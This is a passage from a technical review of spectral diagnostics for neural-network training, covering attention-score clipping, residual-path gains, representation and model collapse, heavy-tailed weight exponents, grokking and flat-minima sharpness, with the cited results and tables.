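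As the new penalty grew stronger, near-unit mass fell from 0.85 to 0.68, 0.58 and 0.52, and failures fell from 16 to 6, 3 and 2. Other penalties that took the same amount of compute left 11 to 13 failures. These results are better evidence than the original prediction test, because every network had the same design. But penalising only the eigenvalues above 1.05 left 8 failures, and steering only the near-unit mass left 10, so near-unit mass doesn't explain the whole reduction. In language models with normalisation, trained on ordinary text, the full penalty cut failures from 11 in 72 runs to 3.

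The method in the singularities paper changes the spectrum more directly. When its gradient alarm goes off, Parametric Singularity Smoothing compresses the largest singular values of the weights and leaves the singular vectors unchanged. The table shows how many of three runs were unstable at each step size. Orthogonal regularisation adds a penalty that pushes singular values towards equality, and query-key normalisation rescales queries and keys before their dot product.

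| Method | BERT, 0.0001 | BERT, 0.0002 | BERT, 0.0004 | GPT-2, 0.0005 | GPT-2, 0.001 | GPT-2, 0.004 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Gradient clipping | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Orthogonal regularisation | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Query-key normalisation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Singular-value smoothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Smoothing also restored training after the loss had exploded. Because smoothing keeps the learned directions and changes only their strengths, this recovery is the strongest evidence here that large singular values help sustain the failure. However, smoothing both shrinks the weights and flattens the spectrum, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of weight size from that of spectral concentration.

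In GPT-2, stability came with a higher final loss, which was 4.5 at the largest step size and 3.8 at the smallest. In BERT, the largest step size gave the best loss, 2.6. Smoothing ran on about 0.1% of training steps and added about 0.2% to the training time.

### Limiting the scores instead

Query-key normalisation is useful as a test of the mechanism because it breaks the link between weights and scores. If $\hat q_i$ and $\hat k_j$ are the rescaled vectors, with lengths of at most $r$, then

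$$|\hat q_i \cdot \hat k_j| \le r^2$$

however large the singular values of $W_q$ and $W_k$ become. In BERT at a step size of 0.0004, all three ordinary runs failed and none of the normalised ones did, which points to runaway scores as the cause in that setting. In GPT-2 at 0.004, all three normalised runs failed. Something else must have gone wrong there, and Qiu and colleagues' Qwen run shows one possibility: they traced its instability to a feed-forward layer.

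The largest test of score control comes from *Kimi K2* (2025), the technical report on a language model with a trillion parameters in total, of which 32 billion are active for any one token. The team trained it with Muon plus a correction called QK-Clip. After each step, the formula in Kimi's announcement compares the largest score with a threshold $t$:

$$c = \min\left(\frac{t}{\max_{i,j}\, q_i^\top k_j},\; 1\right)$$

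*Read on Kimi-K2* (2025), a commentary on the report, explains that the correction works on each attention head separately, multiplying its query and key weights by $\sqrt{c}$. If the threshold is 100 and a head's largest score reaches 400, then $c = 0.25$, and halving both sets of weights brings the score back to 100. Capping the scores alone was not enough, because the dot products could grow too large before the cap was applied.

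*论文专题讲解:Kimi K2* (2025), a Chinese-language commentary, reports measurements from two models. In a mid-sized model trained with plain Muon, attention scores quickly passed 1,000. In Kimi K2, with a threshold of 100, 12.7% of attention heads needed clipping at least once in the first 70,000 steps. After that, every head stayed below the threshold without clipping. The full run covered 15.5 trillion tokens without a loss spike.

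The result shows that training at the trillion-parameter scale can be stable when attention scores are controlled. There was no matching run without clipping, so it doesn't show how an uncontrolled run would have ended. The result does suggest that a temporary correction can be enough. It also suggests tracking the maximum attention score where the scores are available, because it is a more direct warning than a singular value that only sets a loose upper bound on them.

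It may seem odd that Muon needed this correction, since it reduces spikiness. A matrix can have a flat spectrum and still be very large. Weight decay of strength $\gamma$ limits the size. If each Muon update $O_t$ has a spectral norm of 1, then

$$W_{t+1} = (1-\eta\gamma)W_t - \eta O_t$$

can't take a matrix from below $1/\gamma$ to above it. With $\gamma = 0.1$, the limit is 10 for each matrix and therefore 100 for $M$. *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints* derives this kind of constraint more generally. The bound disappears without weight decay, and it rises if the optimiser scales up its updates.

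*Musec* (2026) reports spectral norms of 300 to 400 in the query-key, value-output and feed-forward matrices of a medium-sized GPT model trained with Muon at a very high step size of 0.2. Adding QK-Clip slowed the growth of the query-key norms but left the others large. Musec and SPECTRA, which both clip singular values inside the optimiser, kept the norms of all three groups below 10. *Enhancing LLM Training via Spectral Clipping* introduced SPECTRA to limit the spectral norm of updates.

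Muon does more than prevent runaway attention scores. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025) found that Muon helped some parts of a transformer more than others, even in a model with normalised attention, where the scores never exploded.

### Gain along the residual connections

Signals can also grow on the path that carries them around each layer. In an ordinary transformer, this residual connection adds a layer's output to its unchanged input, so the path itself has a gain of exactly 1. A newer design called hyper-connections keeps several parallel copies of the signal and lets the network learn how to mix them:

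$$x_{l+1} = H_l^{\text{res}} x_l + \left(H_l^{\text{post}}\right)^\top F\left(H_l^{\text{pre}} x_l\right)$$

Here $F$ is the layer's usual computation, $H_l^{\text{pre}}$ combines the copies into its input, and $H_l^{\text{post}}$ distributes its output among them. The matrix $H_l^{\text{res}}$ mixes the copies directly, so a signal that travels through many layers is multiplied by the product of these matrices. A gain of 1.14 per layer compounds to about 2,600 over 60 layers.

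Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *mHC*, measured this effect at the AI company DeepSeek, in a language model with 27 billion parameters and four parallel copies. They used the largest absolute row sum of the product as the forward gain and the largest absolute column sum as the backward gain. These aren't singular values, but they bound the spectral norm:

$$\|A\|_2 \le \sqrt{\|A\|_1\,\|A\|_\infty},$$

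where the two quantities on the right are the column and row gains. The measured gain peaked near 3,000. The loss surged unexpectedly around step 12,000, along with instability in the gradient norm.

Their remedy, manifold-constrained hyper-connections, makes each mixing matrix doubly stochastic, meaning that its entries are non-negative and every row and column sums to 1. Such a matrix has a spectral norm of 1, and so does any product of them, so the bound holds at any depth. The method builds each matrix by exponentiating the entries of a learned matrix, then alternately rescaling its columns and rows. After twenty rounds the result is only approximately doubly stochastic, and the errors compound across layers, but the largest measured gain was about 1.6.

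With the constraint, the surge disappeared and the gradient norm stayed close to that of an ordinary transformer. The final loss was 0.021 lower than the ordinary model's, and training took 6.7% longer. The spectral sign and the instability thus both disappeared at a realistic scale. But the new design also changed how the network computes $H^{\text{pre}}$ and $H^{\text{post}}$, so the mixing matrix was not the only difference.

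Despite a gain of 3,000, the unconstrained model finished training and beat the ordinary transformer on all eight reported benchmarks. On a set of school mathematics problems, for example, it scored 53.2% against 46.7%. The constrained model scored higher still on seven of the eight. A large gain on this path is better read as a warning of unstable training than as a sign that the finished model will be poor.

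Bounding the mixing matrix does not control every source of growth. *Motif 3* (2026), a report on another language model, reports a problem with $H^{\text{post}}$, whose entries can be as large as 2 in DeepSeek's design. Values above 1 can amplify outputs at each layer and produce extreme activations in deep networks. The Motif 3 developers kept the original range early in training, then lowered the upper limit to 1. *TBP-mHC* (2026) identifies the rescaling procedure as a remaining risk, because no finite number of rounds guarantees an exactly doubly stochastic matrix. An excess of 0.8% per layer would compound to a gain of about 1.6 after 60 layers.

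## Detecting the collapse of internal representations

A layer's representation has collapsed when its activations occupy only a few directions. The usual warning sign is a falling effective rank. A monitor that follows only the largest eigenvalue can miss the collapse, because that eigenvalue may hold steady while the others shrink towards zero.

### How collapse can leave the loss unchanged

The training loss depends only on the distinctions the current task needs. A network that tells cats from dogs can reach a low loss with activations that vary along a single line, even if it has lost all the information that would help it tell breeds apart.

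Averages also hide rare cases. Suppose one direction has an activation of 1 for 0.1% of inputs and 0 for the rest. If this direction disappears and the loss on those inputs rises from 1 to 4, the average loss rises by only 0.003. Counts of the directions in use may also barely change, because the direction's variance was only about 0.001.

The damage appears when the network has to learn something new. For a network with one output, the gradient for the final layer's weights $v$ is

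$$\nabla_v L = \tfrac{1}{n}\,\Phi^\top q,$$

where each row of $\Phi$ holds the activations for one of $n$ inputs, and $q$ holds the derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs. If two inputs have identical activations, no change to $v$ can separate them. Earlier layers would have to change, and they may receive little gradient.

### Curvature too weak to learn from

Loss of plasticity means that a trained network learns new tasks less well than a fresh network of the same design. *Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World* (2025) lists growing weights, inactive neurons and falling effective rank as the usual symptoms, but reports that these have not consistently explained the problem. In *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2025), Prakash, He and colleagues attribute it to the eigenvalues of the Hessian, most of which shrink towards zero before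 the network fails to learn.

Their argument uses a simplified network whose outputs are linear in its trainable weights. Under squared error, $K$ steps of gradient descent multiply each component of the error by $(1-\eta\lambda)^K$, where $\lambda$ is the matching eigenvalue of the Gauss–Newton matrix. To shrink a component to a fraction $\gamma$ of its starting size, the eigenvalue must satisfy

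$$\lambda \ge \frac{1-\gamma^{1/K}}{\eta} \approx \frac{\ln(1/\gamma)}{\eta K}.$$

With a step size of 0.01, 1,000 steps and $\gamma = 0.001$, the threshold is 0.69.

| Eigenvalue | Error left after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|
| 0.69 | 0.1% |
| 0.069 | 50% |
| 0.0069 | 93% |

The stability limit $2/\eta$ is 200 here, so the largest useful eigenvalue can be only about 290 times the smallest. Prakash and colleagues count the eigenvalues above the lower threshold and call this count the $\epsilon$-rank.

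Crossing the derived threshold doesn't necessarily mean failure. An eigenvalue just below 0.69 leaves slightly more than 0.1% of the error in its direction, which may be harmless. Failure depends on how much of the new task's error lies in the slow directions, so the $\epsilon$-rank on its own is only a spectral indicator.

For classifiers, the matrix also includes the curvature of the loss with respect to the outputs. In a yes-or-no classifier this factor is $p(1-p)$, which is small when the classifier is confident. A network that begins a new task with confident wrong answers can therefore have weak curvature even if its activations are still varied.

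Prakash and colleagues trained a network on a long series of tasks, each requiring it to tell two ImageNet classes apart. At the start of task 50, the Hessian had a broad bulk of positive eigenvalues. By task 300, nearly all of them had shrunk towards zero. Final accuracy tended to be higher on tasks that began with a larger share of eigenvalues above 0.03.

They then compared ways of preserving plasticity on this series and three others: recognising digits whose pixels are repeatedly scrambled, classifying CIFAR images as new classes arrive, and controlling a simulated ant as the ground's friction changes.

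| Method | Digits | ImageNet pairs | Growing CIFAR | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Lost | Lost | Lost | Lost |
| Reward for high effective rank | Lost | Lost | Lost | Lost |
| Penalty on large weights | Kept | Lost | Kept | Kept |
| Spectral regularisation | Kept | Kept | Lost | Kept |
| Resetting little-used neurons | Kept | Kept | Lost | Kept |
| Weight penalty and layer normalisation | Lost | Kept | Kept | Kept |
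| Weight penalty and rank reward | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept |

Spectral regularisation, which keeps the largest singular value of each weight matrix near 1, worked in three of the four settings but roughly doubled training time. Rewarding high effective rank failed in every setting when used alone, which suggests that low-rank activations are not the whole problem. Adding this reward to spectral regularisation did help on the ImageNet pairs, where spectral regularisation alone failed.

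Methods that preserved plasticity also tended to preserve a broad Hessian spectrum. But these methods also changed the size of the weights and other properties, so the trials don't isolate the spectrum as the cause. Prakash and colleagues describe their causal claim as empirical, and they have no results yet for language models.

Evidence from reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards, has the same difficulty. *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites earlier work that attributes falling effective rank to temporal-difference learning, in which a network learns to match targets built from its own later predictions. If those predictions diverge, that may itself cause severe loss of plasticity. *One Model for All Tasks* (2025) found that an agent's effective rank fell as its performance on Atari games collapsed. Because the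 two fell together, this is not evidence that effective rank falls before performance does.

### Whether rank predicts future learning

A network can have almost full effective rank and still be unable to learn a task. *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Wang, Srinivasa and colleagues, 2026) proves this with a two-layer network and $n$ inputs. The first $n-2$ inputs produce varied activations, so the effective rank is $n-2$. The last two activate no hidden neurons, and they are the only inputs on which the network is wrong, so the output weights receive no gradient. Those weights are all zero, so the hidden layer receives no gradient either. With 100 inputs, the effective rank is 98, yet gradient descent makes no progress at any step size. A sufficiently wide network with random hidden weights would, with high probability, remove most of the error in one step.

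The example is artificial, so Wang and colleagues also tested real checkpoints. They trained small networks on long series of tasks, saved them along the way, and measured how much a few more steps of training reduced the loss on a new task. They then used each indicator to predict which of two checkpoints was more trainable, a choice that guessing would get right half the time.

| Indicator | Changing regression | Scrambled digits | Scrambled clothing images |
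|---|---|---|---|
| Effective rank of activations | 69.8% | 85.8% | 88.9% |
| Rank of the Hessian | 73.4% | 82.1% | 85.2% |
| Optimisation readiness | 98.7% | 90.6% | 97.1% |

The figures are for one further step of training. The networks trained on digits were run on clothing images to test whether the indicators still worked on a different kind of data. The Hessian measure is the number of directions needed to hold 99% of the spectrum's energy. Optimisation readiness is the squared gradient norm divided by the loss, multiplied by a factor that falls as the gradient gets noisier.

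Effective rank contains useful information, but the gradient on the new task is a better guide. On the clothing images, the squared gradient norm alone scored 96.5%. Effective rank has the one practical advantage of not needing labels for the new task.

### Language models trained on their own output

Model collapse is the gradual loss of variety in models that train on text written by earlier models. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *SIGMA*, measure it from a model's responses. A fixed sentence encoder turns each response into a vector of 384 numbers. If these vectors form the columns of $M$, the Gram matrix is $G = MM^\top$, and the measure is

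$$\log\det G = \sum_{i=1}^{384} \log\lambda_i.$$

This sum is very sensitive to the loss of minor directions. If all 384 eigenvalues are equal and one falls to a thousandth of its value, the sum drops by 6.9, while the participation ratio falls only from 384 to about 383.

SIGMA estimates the measure from a sample of the responses. If $G_A$ is the Gram matrix of the sample and $\beta$ is the largest eigenvalue of the unseen remainder, then

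$$\det G_A \;\le\; \det G \;\le\; \prod_{i=1}^{384}\left(\lambda_i(G_A)+\beta\right).$$

Since $\beta$ is unknown, Gu and colleagues assume the worst case, in which every unseen response points the same way. The resulting upper bound can be very loose. Overestimating each factor twofold adds 266 to the logarithm.

Their second method assumes that all responses are independent draws from one distribution. For a sample of $n_A$ out of $n$ responses, this gives

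$$\log\det G \approx \log\det G_A + 384\log(n/n_A).$$

When the sample is a small part of the total, the error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n_A}$. The monitoring method corrects for sample size and tracks the change since the start. Adding a small constant to every eigenvalue keeps the logarithms finite.

They tested both methods on OPT-125M, a small open language model, over 50 generations of training on purely synthetic text. Each generation started from the original weights in one run and from the previous generation's weights in the other.

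| Measure at generation 50 | Weights reset | Weights carried over |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the sampling estimate | −151 | −1,537 |
| Change in the worst-case measure | −142 | −2 |
| Share of word pairs that were distinct | 0.334, from 0.731 | 0.254, from 0.715 |

A drop of 151, spread evenly over 384 directions, cuts each eigenvalue to about 67% of its starting value, while a drop of 1,537 cuts each to about 2%. This difference is strong evidence that carrying the weights over made the loss of variety much worse, at least in this pair of runs.

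The worst-case measure did not detect the larger contraction and even rose by 1,921 at generation 19. In the run with reset weights, the difference between it and the sampling estimate stayed at 8 to 9 points after the start, so their agreement adds little independent evidence.

The sampling estimate was also too erratic for a simple alarm. With weights carried over, it was −1,323 in generation 34, −305 in generation 35 and −1,285 in generation 36. An alarm set at −500 would have gone off in generation 9, stopped in generation 12 and started again in generation 19.

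SIGMA measures variety in the text a model produces, which may differ from variety in its internal activations. Gu and colleagues also left out perplexity, so we can't tell from their results whether the spectrum gives earlier warning than the loss. With reset weights, the simple count of distinct word pairs correlated at 0.93 with the sampling estimate, so it captured much of the same trend.

### Warnings before perplexity rises

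*Silent Collapse* (Zhang, 2026) compares two internal signals with perplexity. The main one is entropy, the average uncertainty of the model's predictions on a fixed set of prompts. The other is drift, how far the average representation moves between generations. Neither is a spectral measure, and Zhang leaves effective rank to future work.

Zhang trained a small language model on its own stories in five runs, each from a different random start. The warning came when either of two signals had contracted past its threshold, which for entropy was half its starting value. Collapse counted as visible when perplexity exceeded five times its previous minimum and did not later recover. The warning came before visible collapse in all five runs, by a median of two generations. However, the planned share of synthetic text reached 100% in generation 4, which was also the median generation for the warning,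 so that schedule may partly explain the warning's timing.

A larger test on GPT-2 shows how much the lead time depends on the definition of collapse. The alarm level was 1.74, half the starting entropy of 3.48.

| Generation | Entropy, uncontrolled | Perplexity, uncontrolled | Entropy, 10% real text | Perplexity, 10% real text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.48 | 30.9 | 3.48 | 30.9 |
| 2 | 2.64 | 23.0 | 1.69 | 32.9 |
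| 3 | 2.12 | 25.2 | 1.71 | 34.0 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 50.1 | 1.79 | 33.8 |
| 7 | 0.87 | 130.0 | 1.98 | 31.9 |
| 10 | 0.78 | 208.0 | 2.21 | 29.7 |

In the uncontrolled run, entropy fell for two generations while perplexity improved, so there was a silent phase. But entropy didn't cross the alarm level until generation 4, when perplexity had already doubled from its minimum. The alarm came three generations before collapse by Zhang's strict definition, but it gave no advance warning of a clear rise in perplexity. The run with 10% real text crossed the same alarm level in generation 2 and never collapsed, so that alarm was false.

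Zhang also used entropy to decide how much synthetic text each generation should contain. This prevented collapse in the story model, which finished with a perplexity of 11.9. With a constant mix containing the same average amount of synthetic text, the model reached 10.9, so limiting synthetic text was enough to prevent collapse without the warning signal. However, Zhang chose that constant after seeing the adaptive runs, and someone starting a new project wouldn't know it in advance.

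### Collapse from the first step of ordinary training

Representations can also collapse in ordinary training on a single task. Gowda and Mittal (2026), in *Representations Have Trajectories*, trained 4,084 networks to recover a linear map from 32 examples, varying the depth, activation function, optimiser and other settings. At intervals they recorded the lowest stable rank in any layer.

| Course of the stable rank | Runs | Reached a loss below 0.001 |
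|---|---|---|
| Always above 1.5 | 1,746 | 35.1% |
| Low, then recovered | 187 | 82.9% |
| Low without clear recovery, effective rank above 1.5 | 1,045 | 41.0% |
| Near 1 at the end, effective rank at most 1.5 | 1,106 | 0.9% |

Near-rank-one activations were clearly associated with failure. In a separate set of image classifiers, all 41 networks with such activations performed no better than chance. But networks with a low stable rank that was not close to one had raw success rates at least as high as those with a high stable rank, and networks that recovered from a low rank did best.

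Exploding activations explain part of the association. When activations grow without limit, one direction usually dominates them, which by itself pushes the rank towards 1. All 152 runs with exploding losses fell into the near-rank-one group, and Gowda and Mittal warn against treating them as evidence that collapse comes first. But these runs make up only 14% of the group, and most of the other 954 simply failed to learn.

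In a larger set of 6,804 runs, all 2,846 networks in the near-rank-one group were already in it at the first measurement, after a single training step. Half of the runs started from deliberately rank-one weights, and 54% of these collapsed, compared with 29% of the rest. The collapse came before the failure to learn, but the starting weights and depth may have caused both. A model that used only the design settings ranked a successful run above a failed one 94.6% of the time. Adding how the stable rank changed during training raised this to 96.6%.

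A nonzero average activation can also make stable rank misleadingly low. ReLU, a common activation function, sets negative values to zero, so its outputs have a positive mean. If the values entering a wide layer are independent and normally distributed around zero, the mean direction holds $1/\pi$ of the total energy. The stable rank then can't exceed about 3.1, even if the activations vary in thousands of directions. Subtracting the mean first avoids this. Gowda and Mittal didn't subtract it, and one of their image networks had a stable rank between about 1.05 and 1.19 yet reached 90.35% accuracy. Its effective rank was at least 10.4.

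High rank doesn't guarantee success either. Eighteen deep image networks kept a stable rank above 1.5 throughout, but all failed because their gradients had vanished. Rank is therefore best read alongside the loss and the gradients.

### Testing the cause by intervention

If low rank stops a network from learning, raising the rank should help. Hofmann and Mäder (2026), in *Force without transmission*, tried this on small language models. They caused collapse by gradually weakening the residual (skip) connections to 2% of normal strength. Every token then had nearly the same representation, and the loss was close to that of a model that predicts tokens only from their overall frequency.

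Adding loss terms that rewarded varied representations did not restore any of the 40 treated copies, although one of the terms produced a gradient about 9% as large as the main training gradient. In nearly all the collapsed networks, almost no gradient reached the query and key weights, because when all tokens look alike, attending to a different one does not change the output.

Gradually restoring the skip connections worked in all 18 networks. When the researchers restored them all at once, the gradient to the query and key weights rose about ten-million-fold before any weight had changed. In most networks the rank was still low then and recovered only with further training, so a low rank at the output didn't prevent learning once gradients could get through.

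A second experiment instead lowered rank by multiplying the step size by 16 for 200 updates. Rank fell below the same collapse threshold within ten updates, but gradients still reached the attention weights, and all eight networks regained their rank without treatment. At 32 times the step size, no network recovered within the time allowed, although rank kept rising. A fall below the threshold can therefore precede either recovery or lasting failure, depending on what caused it.

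Regaining rank also did not mean that a network had fully recovered. After the skip connections were restored, the networks that regained their rank still had losses 0.21 to 0.56 higher than healthy networks at the same step. Some of that gap may be due to training time lost during the collapse.

### Equal loss, different spectra

Even among healthy runs, the normal spectrum depends on the training settings. In *Spectral Lens*, Liu, Paquette and Sous (2026) trained language models of the same design with different batch sizes and compared them at the same loss. The covariance spectra of the final-layer activations differed systematically between batch sizes. Runs that differed only in their random start had spectra much closer to each other than to those of runs with other batch sizes.

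Liu and colleagues measure how quickly the spectrum's smaller eigenvalues decline by fitting $\lambda_j \propto j^{-\alpha}$, where $j$ is an eigenvalue's rank and a larger $\alpha$ means a steeper decline. If this law held for a whole spectrum of 1,000 eigenvalues, the participation ratio would be about 106 at $\alpha = 0.8$ and 34 at $\alpha = 1$. An alarm set to trigger below 50 would go off only for the network with $\alpha = 1$, even if both networks had the same loss.

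Within a model family, a smaller $\alpha$ early in training went with fewer tokens needed to reach the target loss. The average rank correlation was 0.97 for 12-layer models and 0.95 for models with 36 or 48 layers, the largest of which had 3.57 billion parameters. Some of these comparisons involved only four batch sizes, which chance alone would order perfectly one time in 24.

The comparison across families depended on rescaling $\alpha$ within each family so that the lowest value became 0 and the highest became 1. Rescaling needs a whole set of runs, so a single new run can't be compared with a universal alarm level. The range of eigenvalues used in the fit also changed with model size, and in the 36-layer models the early and middle layers gave weak or inconsistent predictions.

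A fixed threshold for effective rank or $\alpha$ could therefore trigger a false alarm after a harmless change in batch size, or miss a real collapse in an architecture whose normal rank is higher. A safer baseline is the value measured in healthy runs with the same architecture and batch size, at the same layer and stage of training, and on the same inputs. When the rank drops below that baseline, the gradient reaching each layer and the loss on rare cases can help show whether the drop is harmful.

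## Judging a finished model and its answers from spectra

After training, weight spectra can also help an engineer choose between models without test data, and the spectra of attention maps or activations can help flag wrong answers while a model runs. Most of these measures are spectral indicators, with alarm levels fitted to past cases. They mostly concern accuracy, which differs from fragility because a model may give the same wrong answer however one disturbs it.

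### Heavy tails in the weights

Charles Martin and Michael Mahoney based their theory of heavy-tailed self-regularization on the weight spectra of trained networks. *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) describes five main phases of a weight matrix. In the last, the distribution of eigenvalues falls off so slowly that the Marchenko–Pastur law for pure noise no longer fits.

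An exponent summarises this tail. For a weight matrix $W$ with $N$ rows and at most $N$ columns, the theory models the density of the large eigenvalues of $W^\top W/N$ as a power law:

$$\rho(\lambda) \propto \lambda^{-\alpha}, \qquad \lambda_{\min} \le \lambda \le \lambda_{\max}$$

The fit works as follows:

1. Compute the eigenvalues, which are the squared singular values of $W$ divided by $N$.
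2. Pick a cut-off $\lambda_{\min}$ and estimate the exponent from the $n$ eigenvalues at or above it. For a tail with no upper limit, the maximum-likelihood estimate is $\alpha = 1 + n/\sum_i \ln(\lambda_i/\lambda_{\min})$.
3. Find the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the real and the fitted eigenvalues.
4. Try other cut-offs and keep the one with the smallest gap.

If the top eigenvalues are 1, 2, 4 and 8, the exponent $\alpha$ is 1.96 with a cut-off of 1 and 2.44 with a cut-off of 2. Real layers have far more eigenvalues, but Prakash and Martin (2026) still warn in *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* that the exponent is very sensitive to the cut-off.

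A smaller exponent means a heavier tail. At $\alpha = 2$, one in ten of the tail eigenvalues is more than ten times the cut-off, compared with one in a thousand at $\alpha = 4$. Liu and colleagues fitted a different exponent to activations, one that describes how fast eigenvalues fall with rank. A rank exponent of 1 corresponds to a density exponent of 2, and a steeper fall with rank gives a smaller density exponent.

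Prakash and Martin interpret the values like this:

| Exponent of a layer | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| Above about 5 or 6 | Close to random, little learned |
| From 2 to about 5 or 6 | Healthy |
| Exactly 2 | Ideal |
| Below 2 | Overfitted to the training data |

They consider the boundary at 2 hard and the upper one loose, because the upper one depends on the shape of the matrix. They support the value 2 with a theory they call semi-empirical. If the boundary at 2 held reliably, $2/\alpha$ would be a spectral stress, but the evidence so far is too mixed to treat it as one.

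*Multiplicative noise and heavy tails in stochastic optimization* (2020) notes that a heavy tail can come from strong correlations among the weights or from individual weights with extreme values. Correlations suggest that a layer has learned some structure, but a heavy tail caused by a few extreme weights may not.

### Ranking models without test data

*Heavy-Tailed Universality Predicts Trends in Test Accuracies* (2019) linked smaller exponents to better generalisation, meaning accuracy on new data, in large pretrained networks. A later comparison covered hundreds of published vision and language models. Its preferred score combined the exponent of each layer $l$ with the size of the layer's largest eigenvalue:

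$$\hat\alpha = \sum_l \alpha_l \log \lambda_{\max,l}$$

This score tracked trends in model quality better than the norms used in classical learning theory did. But most published models are good, and they differ from one another in many ways at once.

Martin and Mahoney (2021), in *Post-mortem on a deep learning contest*, looked at a more varied collection of networks. The contest had asked entrants to predict how well 150 image networks would generalise, of which 96 classified CIFAR-10 images and 54 classified photographs of house numbers. Networks in the same group had the same depth and differed only in training settings such as batch size and weight decay.

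The house-number networks produced a Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within every group reverses when one pools the groups. An invented example shows how this can happen:

| Network | Exponent | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Shallow, first settings | 3.0 | 80% |
| Shallow, second settings | 2.6 | 82% |
| Deep, first settings | 4.0 | 90% |
| Deep, second settings | 3.6 | 92% |

At each depth, the network with the smaller exponent is more accurate. Across all four networks, however, the correlation between exponent and accuracy is $+0.84$, because the deep networks have both larger exponents and higher accuracy. Someone who picked the network with the smallest exponent would choose a shallow one with 82% accuracy.

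The contest data showed much the same pattern. Among house-number networks of the same depth, the exponent fell as accuracy rose, but across all depths it rose with accuracy. The logarithm of the largest eigenvalue tended to rise with accuracy at a fixed depth and fall with it across all depths. Classical theory predicts a fall, so only the pooled data agreed with it. For the CIFAR-10 networks, neither trend reversed when the depths were pooled. Some of the trend lines fit the data poorly.

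Martin and Mahoney conclude that the exponent is suited to comparing training settings and the largest eigenvalue to comparing architectures, which may be why the product of the two did well in the earlier survey. The exponent is therefore safest for choosing between training runs of a single design. Even then, it ranks models by accuracy and does not measure how large a disturbance they can withstand.

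### Losing generalisation after grokking

In grokking, a network first learns its training examples almost perfectly while doing badly on new ones, and much later its test accuracy rises sharply. Prakash and Martin kept training after this point and found that test accuracy could fall again while training accuracy stayed perfect. They call this fall anti-grokking.

In their main experiment, they trained a small three-layer network without weight decay on a subset of MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Test accuracy peaked after about a million steps and had dropped to about 50% by ten million. That is well above the 10% expected from guessing among ten digits, though they describe it as a return to chance.

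| Exponent | Before grokking | Peak test accuracy | After the collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| First layer | 5.0 | 3.6 | 0.9 |
| Second layer | 2.9 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| Average | 4.0 | 2.9 | 1.1 |

Both layers fell well below 2 in the collapsed network, as the theory predicts. The peak fits the theory less well, since Prakash and Martin give the average there as about 2 but the measured value is 2.9. Before grokking, the second layer was already in the healthy range and the first was barely in it, a difference that the average does not show.

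In a second experiment, a small transformer learned modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. Test accuracy again collapsed, but this time the exponent rose, so an alarm set to go off below 2 would have missed the collapse. The power law covered the whole spectrum instead of just the tail, which made the fit unreliable, and Prakash and Martin advise inspecting such spectra by eye.

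Prakash and Martin rely mainly on a different signal, which they call a correlation trap. This is an eigenvalue that lies far above the noise edge even after they shuffle the entries of a weight matrix, so it points to a few unusually large weights or a nonzero average. More traps appeared as the digit network collapsed, and weight decay reduced both the traps and the loss of accuracy. They also found traps in OpenAI's open-weight models with 20 and 120 billion parameters, which are working language models, so a trap doesn't by itself mean that a model has stopped generalising.

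They report that the size of the weights and three other measures followed grokking but did not identify the collapse. The earlier workshop version, *Grokking and Generalization Collapse* (2025), reports more cautiously that two of these, activation sparsity and a measure of circuit complexity, changed at the collapse but did not clearly identify it.

Both networks are small, and Martin develops WeightWatcher, the software that computes the exponents and detects the traps. In the digit experiment, the exponent fell below 2 at about the same time as accuracy dropped. An independent test on larger models would be valuable, especially if it recorded how many steps before the collapse each warning sign appeared.

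### Flat minima and the rescaling objection

A rival approach is to judge a finished network by the curvature of its loss. Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber argued in *Flat Minima* (1997) that networks generalise better when the loss around their weights is flat. The intuition is that new data shift the loss surface slightly, which raises the loss more where the surface is sharply curved. If the shift is 0.1 along the sharpest direction, the loss rises by 0.01 when the curvature in that direction is 2 and by 0.5 when it is 100. Nitish Keskar and colleagues revived the idea in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning* (2016), where they found that large-batch training led to sharper minima and worse generalisation.

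The trouble is that sharpness depends on how one writes the network down. Take a network with two weights that multiplies its input by $a$ and then by $b$, and suppose the correct output equals the input. For an input of 1, the loss is

$$L(a,b) = \tfrac{1}{2}(ab-1)^2.$$

Every pair with $ab = 1$ is a perfect solution and computes the same function. The Hessian at such a pair is

$$H = \begin{pmatrix} b^2 & 1 \\ 1 & a^2 \end{pmatrix},$$

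with eigenvalues 0 and $a^2 + b^2$. The sharpness is therefore 2 at $a = b = 1$ and about 100 at $a = 10$, $b = 0.1$. At $a = 100$, $b = 0.01$ it is about 10,000. Since the function never changes, neither does its accuracy on new data.

Laurent Dinh and colleagues made this objection for real networks in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize for Deep Nets* (2017). In a ReLU network, multiplying the weights going into a layer by a positive constant and dividing the weights coming out by the same constant leaves the outputs unchanged but can make the sharpness very large.

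The usual reply is to measure each disturbance relative to the size of the weight it changes. If $D$ is a diagonal matrix of the weights' absolute values, the rescaled Hessian in the example is

$$DHD = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix},$$

whose largest eigenvalue is 2 for every solution. Jungmin Kwon and colleagues built a training method on this kind of adaptive sharpness in *ASAM* (2021).

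| | $a = 1$, $b = 1$ | $a = 10$, $b = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Output for input $x$ | $x$ | $x$ |
| Ordinary sharpness | 2 | 100 |
| Loss after adding 0.1 to $b$ | 0.005 | 0.5 |
| Adaptive sharpness | 2 | 2 |
| Loss after raising $b$ by 10% | 0.005 | 0.005 |

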